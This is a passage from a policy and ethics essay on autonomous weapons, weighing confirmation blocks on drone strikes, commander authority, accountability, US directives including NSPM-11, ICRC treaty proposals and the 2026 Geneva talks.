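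In the other, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a point from which the drone can drop a bomb without damaging either building, and permits the attack, although it may kill the people in the taxi. The search begins with the most effective weapon and moves to a less effective one only if the expected harm is too great for the target's military importance. In the designers' invented test figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and endangered them within 20 feet.

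In both cases the drone has already identified the enemy with confidence, so the scenarios test whether the governor can apply rules about cemeteries and hospitals. Neither tests the check that stops the drone from attacking the pickup truck. Arkin and colleagues say they assume a machine can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, and they concede this was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

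The test of the responsibility advisor was even less demanding. A member of the team posed as a new user, and the software displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions for two missions. The test did not measure whether reading them improved anyone's decisions, which Arkin and colleagues left to later experiments. The advisor was only partly built, and the interface for overrides was still a concept.

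Arkin called his work on ethical software "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in a 2007 report, in a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Ten years later, in the UNODA chapter, Arkin thought such software was probably still a decade or two away from use in battle. He also told Communications of the ACM that researchers who submit projects like this get little or no feedback from the Defense Department, and that he did not know whether the department would use the design.

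### Who answers for the shot

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to fully autonomous weapons because he thinks nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do. In his view, blaming the commanding officer would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. Arkin and colleagues reply that armies can solve the problem by having people accept responsibility explicitly at each stage, from writing the rules to launching the weapon.

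That reply is most convincing when officers override the block. If two officers look at this truck, read the warnings and enter their codes, they have chosen to attack it, and an investigator knows whom to question. Arkin and his colleagues say that the weapon then stops being an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the soldier.

Public opinion seems to follow the same distinction. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. Respondents held a soldier most responsible for the lethal errors of a robot under his direct control, and blamed the robot's designer 31 per cent less for those errors than for an autonomous robot's. Forty per cent thought an autonomous robot was itself responsible to a significant extent, although blaming a robot would be little use to a court. Fifty-nine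 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young, educated Western man who liked robots, so other groups may see it differently.

The reply is less convincing when the drone is certain enough to fire without anyone lifting the block. If it scores a truck at 97 per cent and destroys it, and the truck turns out to be a farmer's, the only person who accepted responsibility that day may be the operator who typed her name before take-off, having never seen the truck. Even if the machine's scores were accurate, it would be wrong about three in every 100 trucks it scored at 97 per cent. An overridable block makes people clearly answerable for the doubtful shots they let through, but it does not answer Sparrow's objection when the machine is confident and wrong.

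The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) offers a way to cover more of these cases. He describes a drone crew watching a man dig in the ground. An analyst studies the video and concludes that the man is planting a bomb, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The operator would not fire without the analyst's conclusion, and the analyst would not pass it on unless he expected the operator to act on it. They share the aim of killing the man if and only if they know that he is planting a bomb. On Miller's account, each is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

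Miller extends this responsibility to the authorities who deploy a weapon whose risks they knew or should have known, and to designers and manufacturers who had the same information. In the case of the farmer's truck, those who share responsibility could include the official who set the threshold, whoever wrote the rules of engagement, and the commander who chose to send the drone over a farm road. In Miller's view, the drone bears no responsibility because machines cannot understand moral reasons or act on them.

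If eight people share the responsibility, each may blame the other seven. Miller would have armies write the shared duties into each job in advance, and courts punish people according to their contribution, with commanders usually punished more severely than their subordinates. He also thinks a whole unit could be criminally liable for a very bad outcome. Naming two officers on an override is a simple version of the same idea, but the record should also name the officer who supplied the intercepted call.

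Recording who lifted the block is not enough if that person had no chance to judge. Miller asks whether the people supervising a weapon have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable decision each time. He is thinking mainly of stopping weapons, and he would prohibit those that no human can stop once they are active, but the same condition should apply to lifting a block. If the operator has ten seconds and the same blurred picture as the drone, investigators can blame her afterwards, but her approval does not make the farmers any safer.

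Miller relaxes the condition for some emergencies. If many enemy aircraft are attacking and no civilians are in the area, one decision at the start may cover the whole engagement, because nobody could review every shot. That exception does not apply to a farm road behind the front, because civilians use the road and a truck that gets away may do no harm.

Accountability can also make officers too cautious. An officer who expects an investigation whenever she lifts the block, and never when she leaves it on, will tend to leave it on even when she has good evidence of the target's identity. The overridable block then works much like an absolute one. To avoid this, an army would have to review some decisions to leave the block on too. Miller's account allows for that, because it makes people responsible for what they jointly fail to do as well as for what they do.

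### When the radio link fails

If the enemy jams the radio, nobody can lift the block or press the red button. So the designers must decide in advance what the drone will do, and the main options would have very different results for the truck.

| Rule when the link fails | Truck at 80 per cent | Truck at 97 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the block and attack confirmed targets | Spared, and nobody can lift the block | Attacked, and nobody can stop it |
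| Treat silence as permission | Attacked | Attacked |
| Hold all fire | Spared | Spared |

The first rule makes the overridable block absolute. The enemy can then protect trucks of uncertain identity by jamming the link, because the officer with the intercepted call cannot use it to lift the block. The second rule removes the block. It is the worst of the three for civilians, since the drone would attack more freely when people could give it the least information, and a hill between the drone and its operator could have the same effect as a jammer.

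Holding all fire best fits Miller's view, because no human can stop a supervised drone that has lost its link. But it gives up much of what armies want from autonomy. Arkin's chapter for UNODA lists the need to keep working when communications fail among the reasons military robots are becoming more autonomous. Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly find and attack targets under jamming, would be of little use under such a rule.

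If the officer instructs the drone before launch to attack any vehicle above 75 per cent once it loses contact, he only lowers the threshold for part of the flight. He can't apply his judgement to the truck, because he has not seen it and has no intercepted call about it, and he has only the weaker kind of responsibility that the operator accepted when she typed her name. If the drone has enough fuel, it could instead fly back until it regains the link and send the officers its picture, though the truck may be gone by the time they reply.

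## The case for leaving the decision with the commander

Either kind of block makes an officer who has heard the driver talk about ammunition get past the software before the drone will attack. People who would leave the decision with the commander think this is backwards. They want the drone to send him the picture and report that its identification is only 80 per cent certain, much as a scout reports something half-seen, and then to follow his order.

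### What the commander knows and answers for

A drone's camera may watch a truck for two minutes. The commander may know that the truck left an ammunition depot last night, or that today is market day and the valley's farmers are on the road. That knowledge can lead the commander to prevent an attack the drone would have made, or to permit one it would not have made.

The commander may also know what will happen if the truck gets away, which affects how certain he needs to be before attacking. This is the best argument for leaving the decision with him, because the drone would lack that information even if its scores were perfectly accurate. But the argument applies only to officers who have the information, and how well they judge in practice is an empirical question.

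The commander is also legally responsible for the attack. If he could be tried for the strike, it seems fair to leave the decision to him.

This argument, like Article 36's objection to fixing a commander's decisions in algorithms, is weaker against software that holds fire than against software that attacks. A block can only prevent attacks, so it cannot make the commander guilty of one. He might have to explain to his superiors why an enemy convoy got through, which would be unfair if the software had stopped him from firing, but a record of the blocked shot would clear him.

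The remaining complaint is that a weapon should fire when its commander orders it to. Suppose an officer sends a platoon across a bridge, relying on drones to cover the road behind it. If the drones hold fire on an enemy truck because dust and bad light make it hard to identify, his soldiers may die, and next time he will ask for a weapon without a block. Telling him the confidence threshold for firing in advance helps only a little, since he cannot predict what confidence score the next truck will get.

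Whether that makes the drone unreliable depends on what the army required. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the army required the drone to hold fire below 95 per cent, a drone that holds fire at 80 has performed as required. The officer on the bridge may still have good reason to want a different requirement.

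A block doesn't necessarily break the chain of command. Officers in the field have to follow orders that come down from civilian leaders through the generals. If the defence secretary forbids attacks on trucks identified with less than 95 per cent confidence, that is an order from above, whether it reaches the officer on paper or in the drone's software. The objection that a block breaks the chain of command is much stronger when somebody outside that chain, such as the company that sold the drone, has installed it.

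An officer can disobey a written order in an emergency and defend himself afterwards, but an absolute block in the weapon's software takes that option away.

### When the commander is not looking

Suppose drones report 100 doubtful trucks in a month, each with an accurately estimated 80 per cent chance of being military, and an officer answers in time for 60 of them. The designers still have to decide what the drones do about the other 40. Attacking them all will hit about eight civilian trucks, while holding fire will let about 32 military trucks escape.

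A drone that holds fire until somebody answers has an overridable block, even if the army calls it something else. The block may be much easier to override than Arkin's, with one button instead of two codes and a list of violations. If the drone instead attacks when nobody answers, it has no block, and it attacks those 40 trucks without a commander having judged them.

The reason for trusting the commander over the drone was that he knew about the depot, the market and the phone call. A defender could reply that he made his judgement that morning, when he approved strikes on military vehicles and chose a drone that attacks at 80 per cent confidence. He did make a decision then, but he did not yet know those things.

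### What the American directive requires

US policy leaves room for that kind of advance decision. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. It adds that human judgement means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

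In 2021 an American colonel working on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, department official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

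Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that neither the 2012 directive nor its revision makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate, or who decides. The revision also removed several references to "control", a word US delegates have repeatedly objected to in international talks. A Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement, and that focusing on judgement was cleaner.

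The clause closest to a block requires a weapon to end an attack, or get more input from an operator, when it cannot stay within the intended constraints. Whether this clause applies to the pickup truck depends on what the commander intended. If he wanted strikes only on confirmed military vehicles, confirmation is one of those constraints, and a drone that cannot confirm the truck must stop or ask the operator. But if he accepted a drone that attacks at 75 per cent confidence, attacking a truck identified with 80 per cent confidence is within his intentions, so the clause does not prevent it.

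On the most natural reading of the directive, uncertainty about identity triggers a block only when somebody has made it a condition. Even then, the block can be overridden, since further input from one operator can let the attack continue. The directive could be read more strictly, because before the Pentagon formally develops most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets", a term that would include the farmers. But the same provision ties this requirement to the intent of the commander and operator, and it sets no level of certainty.

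The directive's safeguards mostly make a weapon do what its commander intends, but the commander can be mistaken about the target. Designers must minimize "unintended engagements", in which the weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A drone that wanders off and destroys a farmer's truck has caused one. If the commander instead selects the truck on his screen, believing that it carries ammunition, the drone may destroy it just as he intended. Read literally, the definition would not count this as an unintended engagement. He must still obey the law of war, but the directive does not require engineers to protect farmers from his mistake.

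Human Rights Watch also pointed out that the new definition could leave out some accidental harm to civilian infrastructure, because it covers force "against" unintended targets, while the 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" them. The official who briefed campaigners said the aim was to broaden the definition. The final text does include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

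The current directive is less explicit than the old one about lost communications. In 2012 the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking targets after losing their radio link, unless an authorized operator had already selected those targets. The 2023 directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure but does not prescribe what a weapon should do when they occur.

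Part of the old rule remains in the definitions. A semi-autonomous drone may attack only what an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose its own targets once an enemy jams the link has an autonomous mode and normally needs the senior officials' approval. But neither version has an equivalent rule for a drone that is autonomous from the start. It may keep attacking under jamming as long as it stays within its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack, because there is no operator to ask.

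A commander in the field must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval. Substantial changes to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new review, first before development and again before fielding. So if the Pentagon approved a drone with a fixed 95 per cent threshold, an officer who had a technician lower it to 60 might well breach the directive. The Pentagon's research chief must also oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous weapons. American policy allows officials to impose a block that field commanders cannot lift, but does not require one.

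The approval process has weak points. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Congress has since required notice of waivers and, until the end of 2029, yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The June 2026 memorandum

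Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive so that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires a yearly review of the directive, which CSIS notes is the first time the policy has had a fixed revision cycle. Each review would cover any certainty threshold that officials wrote into the directive.

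An official who wanted to remove blocks could cite the words about respecting the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as the properly designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". But an order to destroy a truck that everyone knows is a farmer's has no lawful objective, so a drone that does not carry it out does not disrespect the chain of command.

The case of the doubtful truck is harder, because destroying the enemy's vehicles on that road is a lawful objective even if this truck turns out to be a farmer's. The definition doesn't settle how sure the commander has to be about each truck, which is a question for the law of war. It also doesn't settle who should decide when the commander is satisfied that an attack is lawful but the drone's score is below the threshold.

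The memorandum's clause making commanders accountable covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and Americans' civil liberties. This is narrower than the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests, which presents the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. The clause does not address who is responsible for a mistaken strike, so people still have to look to the law of war and the existing directive for that.

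Hegseth's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December no public report of an updated directive had appeared, so the January 2023 text remained the latest public version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, described plans for a new military command for drones and robots but did not mention a revised directive.

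The Pentagon may have changed the policy quietly. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. But Hegseth must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so a revision would be hard to hide from them.

Nobody outside the government can say what the update does about doubtful targets. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, raised the possibility that the update would radically change the American approach. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids a certainty threshold. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. Corrective action might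 include lifting a block on firing that was applied in error, as well as stopping a bad attack.

### Who may set a limit the commander cannot remove

The memorandum's rules for companies are much stricter. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that service members depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

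Many observers saw this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. In February, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban on using its AI in fully autonomous weapons, and by June the company was blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

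Anthropic's limit ruled out a whole category of weapons, so it would have kept the company's AI out of our drone even if the drone were 99 per cent certain about every truck. The dispute still bears on who may tell a commander that he cannot use a weapon as he wishes.

The government has a good case against letting a supplier block a weapon from firing. A company's managers cannot see the battlefield and do not answer to voters or military courts. If they could switch off a model during a campaign, soldiers who relied on it might die. Commanders also cannot plan operations that depend on a weapon if its maker might disable it.

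A company can reply that it is entitled to decide what it sells. It may know better than its customer how often its software mistakes one thing for another, and if it thinks its product will kill the wrong people, it has a reason not to supply it for that job. This supports a right to refuse a contract or to insist on conditions before signing, but it gives much less support to keeping a hidden switch in a weapon after delivery.

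None of this counts against a limit that the state chooses for itself:

| Limit | Who can change it | Effect of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| The company can disable its AI after delivery | The company | Agencies must prevent this |
| The company's terms exclude autonomous weapons | The company, though the Pentagon can buy elsewhere | The company may lose its contracts if it repeatedly limits government use |
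| The Pentagon orders a block that field officers cannot lift | The Pentagon | Nothing forbids it |
| Congress requires such a block by law | Congress | The memorandum must give way to the law |

If the Pentagon ordered a block and controlled its settings, a company that wrote the code would have no power to prevent the weapon's use. The officer on the farm road might not notice any difference from a supplier's limit, since the drone would hold fire in both cases. But he could complain to his own superiors, who could change the rule and would be accountable for it.

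Legislation is also compatible with the chain of command as the White House describes it. In the memorandum, authority and accountability run unbroken "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out the mission, and a law passed by Congress is part of that democratic process.

A Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but their final passage was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On the day Trump signed the memorandum, a House committee approved a more limited version that directed the Pentagon to update its directive but left more of the details to the department.

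### Gallego's objections and the administration's case

A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire, and to the deaths of civilians in countries that host American troops. Those countries might then restrict US access to their bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could try to trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing about these risks, and whether anyone in the group developing autonomous weapons was assigned to prevent and respond to civilian harm.

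Gallego's objections matter here because they are about what commanders need. A drone that attacks an American truck with a broken transponder kills the commander's own soldiers. A confirmation block would protect them as well as the farmers, so a commander may want one even if he resents it when it stops his strike. However, Gallego did not ask for such a block, and one of the changes that worried him was a reduction in commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

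The administration argues that delay does harm too. In its memorandum, it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and made the military dependent on single suppliers. It says America's competitors, meanwhile, have fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It promises the armed forces AI that will be available when it matters most, and claims that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. It also calls for rigorous testing as a safeguard while adoption speeds up.

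A more accurate missile fired at a military truck is less likely to kill farmers in the next field, but if the truck actually belongs to the farmers, greater accuracy makes the missile more likely to kill them. Better identification software would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but someone would still have to decide whether to fire in those that remained.

An official also told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A commander who only monitors can abort a strike, but a block that held fire until he approved would give him more control over strikes on the trucks whose identity is uncertain.

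The administration would rather the government set the limits than leave them to its suppliers. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

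Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo that officials can treat as guidance, while the directive on autonomous weapons is binding policy. But if the Pentagon is to set its own limits, it needs people to help project teams build them in. In February the division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

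## The case for prohibiting or confining the weapons instead

Whether the drone over the farm road holds fire, asks an operator or follows its commander's order, somebody has already sent it to look for trucks to destroy. Many critics object to that earlier decision. They would ban some autonomous weapons and keep the rest out of areas where there are civilians.

### Why critics reject both kinds of block

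When a truck scores above the threshold, the block doesn't apply, and the weapon can fire without anyone having chosen that truck. Letting an officer lift the block adds a human decision only about trucks that score below the threshold. This doesn't satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never pick out people to kill, because the machine still selects the other trucks on its own.

Critics also argue that machines lack the judgement needed to block the right strikes. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, so carrying a rifle does not show that a man is fighting. A decommissioned tank may be standing in a playground for children to climb on. Neutral troops and peacekeepers may also have weapons and vehicles in the area. Telling these apart from lawful targets requires understanding the situation and often its politics.

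A confirmation block has the same weakness, because the software may report 97 per cent confidence in a target when that figure reflects only its recognition of a rifle. Designers could raise the threshold until the weapon almost never fires, which would be safe, but an army would then have little reason to buy it.

A further, political objection is that a weapon with an ethics module looks acceptable before anyone has shown that the module works. A 2015 article in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* called Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the software that checks each proposed shot against stored rules, an "ethical smoke-screen". The governor's best-known tests lend the objection some support, because they started with enemies the simulated drone had already identified.

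Whether a block does harm in this way depends on what the army would have done without it. If the army would have sent the drone over the farm road anyway, a block that stops half of its mistaken attacks saves lives. But if the defence ministry would have refused to fly an unblocked drone there, and agrees because the new one has a block, the farmers face a risk they would otherwise have avoided, even if the block works as advertised. Showing that the software works therefore doesn't settle the smoke-screen charge, which is about how ministries behave.

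### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions, and limits on every weapon that the prohibitions leave.

The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC is especially worried about machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after someone switches it on. If a drone keeps learning after it is tested in May, a commander can infer little from the test about what it will attack in July. "Sufficiently" is hard to apply. Engineers can freeze an image-recognition network, test it on thousands of pictures and still be unable to explain why it labelled a particular truck as military, and the proposal does not specify how much explanation is enough.

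The second prohibition covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person, so a drone that looked for human shapes carrying rifles would be illegal however well it recognised them.

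The ICRC gives several reasons for treating human targets differently. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread. Police forces could use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals could acquire or modify them, and a block in the original software would be little help once somebody had replaced it.

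The ban on targeting people might not save the farmers in the pickup, because the drone's target profile describes a vehicle and they would be killed as its occupants. The limits on the remaining weapons protect them instead.

### How confinement removes doubt before launch

The most important limit is on the type of target. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon strikes. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service.

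The ICRC would also limit how long the weapon is active, how large an area it covers and the scale of its operation. The weapon could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise it and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

| Limit | A drone hunting pickups on a farm road | A drone hunting military radars in an area without civilians |
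|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Forbidden, because a pickup is not military by nature | Allowed |
| Situation | Forbidden, because civilians use the road | Allowed while civilians stay away |
| Area and duration | A small area and short flight would not make it lawful | Required, so that commanders can foresee what it may strike |
| Supervision | Would not make it lawful | Required, with a way to switch it off |

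These limits reduce the commander's uncertainty before take-off. Under the ICRC's approach, commanders have to assess every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Nobody can do that for a drone that might meet any vehicle in a farming valley over six hours, but it is much more feasible for one that spends 20 minutes searching a small, empty area for one kind of radar.

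Confinement can also make a flagged vehicle more likely to be military, without any change to the software. Suppose a drone's software flags as targets 90 per cent of the military vehicles in view and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones, it would flag 9 military vehicles and 9 or 10 civilian ones, so about half the flagged vehicles would be civilian. Over a stretch of desert with 10 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones that have strayed in, only about one flagged vehicle in 90 would be civilian.

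That is a strong argument for confinement, because commanders can often judge civilian traffic on a road more easily than the meaning of a confidence score. But they can misjudge the traffic too. Families may stay behind when an army declares a valley empty, and may then face the burden of proof that Article 36 warned about. The ICRC's condition is that civilians are actually absent, which an announcement cannot guarantee.

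Confinement does not remove every doubt about a target. A tank is military by nature, but its crew may be trying to surrender, and a warship may belong to a neutral country. Recognition software can also mistake a bulldozer for a tank. A confirmation block would be useful in these cases, and the ICRC's proposal does not exclude one. The two approaches conflict only when someone uses a block to justify sending the weapon among civilians.

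Most existing practice is already close to the ICRC's limits. Armies generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons, and many are stationary. But the ICRC thinks armies are loosening these constraints, and the V2U's reported ability to attack under jamming shows why they would want to. The limits would restrict some armies more than others. An army whose enemy drives tanks could still use autonomous drones against them, while one whose enemy moves ammunition in pickups would need a human to select each truck, and jamming might prevent that.

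Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. According to Anews, it would ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. For the second ban, the ICRC's criterion is predictability rather than control. A drone that reliably attacks every vehicle on a road and cannot be recalled might count as predictable but not as meaningfully controlled.

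The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon only if they meaningfully control it, and that such control requires users to understand how it works. On that view, an operator who accepts responsibility before take-off has only agreed to be blamed for a choice she will not make.

### Sparrow's argument from respect

If engineers built a drone that never mistook a farmer for a fighter, most of the objections so far would disappear. Robert Sparrow thinks one would remain, because using a machine to kill fighters may still fail to respect them.

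Sparrow builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that even hostile treatment must be directed at the other person as a person, in a way one could in principle justify to him. Nagel used this idea to explain why soldiers may attack enemy fighters but not civilians. A soldier can say to the man he shoots, "You were trying to kill us," but he has no comparable justification to give the man's children. Sparrow argues that if Nagel's idea is the basis for the duty of distinction, we also owe respect to the fighters whom the duty allows us to kill. An autonomous weapon cannot show that respect, since it has no attitude towards anyone.

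If Sparrow is right, no certainty threshold would prevent the wrong he describes. Two fighters in an ammunition truck would be wronged as much if they were identified with 100 per cent certainty as with 80. An override would help only with the doubtful shots that an officer reviews.

Sparrow's argument is strongest if the drone itself kills the fighters. If the commander kills them, using the drone as a means, the case looks more like artillery. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may never know who was there, and few people think this alone makes shelling soldiers disrespectful.

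Sparrow accepts that the argument is weaker on this second view, because what counts as respect is then partly a matter of convention. But he thinks conventions can matter morally. How soldiers treat enemy corpses, for example, is partly conventional, but mutilating one can still be seriously wrong. He concludes that the argument is strong enough to support a ban, though weaker than some critics have claimed.

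A reader who thinks of the drone as a tool may well not accept that conclusion. If respect depends on convention, what counts as respect can change, and soldiers who grow up with autonomous weapons may come to regard them as they regard shells. The argument also barely applies to a drone that destroys an unattended radar.

Sparrow concedes that confining the weapons to narrow domains could make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and that the ethical case for using them there is stronger than critics have admitted. He doubts that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, will be ethical for the foreseeable future. But setting aside the argument from respect, he finds that none of the objections he reviews rules out every constrained use. An ICRC lawyer could accept all of this and permit constrained uses, though Sparrow still wants a prohibition on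 grounds of respect.

### What a ban might cost civilians

The main argument against a ban is that it could prevent the use of weapons that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin argues that robots, besides being able to wait, could have better sensors than people, combine information faster and avoid the cognitive biases and anger that lead soldiers to shoot the wrong person. He compares machines with human soldiers, so he accepts that a machine may make mistakes as long as it makes fewer than they do.

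If soldiers wrongly attacked 8 civilian vehicles in every 100 attacks and a drone wrongly attacked 3, replacing the soldiers with drones would spare 5 vehicles and their occupants per 100 attacks. Anyone who still wanted a ban would have to explain why the more frequent human mistakes were preferable, which would be difficult for someone persuaded only by Sparrow's argument.

Sparrow answers that Arkin's standard assumes a controversial moral view, that whether it is right to use the weapon depends only on the outcomes. This is a fair reply to the claim that lower casualties are enough to justify using it, but many people who reject that moral view still think sparing five families matters a great deal.

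The comparison also leaves out how often armies would attack. A cheap drone that risks no pilot may fly many more missions. At the error rates above, 200 attacks by soldiers would hit 16 civilian vehicles, and 1,000 attacks by drones would hit 30. Arkin also compares today's soldiers with machines he expects to exist later. Sparrow accuses him of underestimating how hard it is to build a robot that can reliably recognise a lawful target, especially from a moving aircraft in poor light.

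The reply is a stronger objection to a total ban than to the ICRC's proposal. Under that proposal, armies could keep autonomous defences against missiles, where speed saves lives, and could still use better sensors to help human pilots see whether a truck is full of children. They would lose whatever benefit comes from letting a machine select people or pickup trucks by itself, which is the use with the weakest evidence of any benefit.

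### What the states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the elements at a later meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They characterise the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them and set out related prohibitions. They also require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, and include measures to reduce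 risk and preserve accountability.

The characterisation would cover the drone over the farm road. In the chair's reading, which the UN recorded a few hours before the adoption, coverage depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon is covered if people give it a category of targets, such as military vehicles, and it picks the individual targets itself. The chair distinguished such a category from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, so the characterisation might not cover drones sent after one known tank formation.

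Nothing suggests that the elements say what to do when a target's identity is in doubt. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no such clause and no certainty threshold, and the chair mentioned neither in his account of what the group adopted. A rule on doubt would have had to be added in the final stage, when delegations were mostly cutting text.

The draft's provisions that come closest to a rule on uncertain targets apply before the attack. It would prohibit using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. A commander could apply those provisions and decide that the farm road is too unpredictable for the drone. If he sent it anyway, the provisions would not determine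 whether it may attack a truck identified with 80 per cent confidence.

Later drafts dropped several protections. According to the ICRC, earlier drafts restricted the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not. It also did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for both provisions in August, but neither was among the main changes the chair described when he presented a revised text on 3 September. He had also removed a paragraph that, in the December draft, said states "shall" refrain from manufacturing or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

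Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Both accepted the report as a basis for negotiating something stronger. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text.

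At the convention's Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also caused several meetings to be cancelled.

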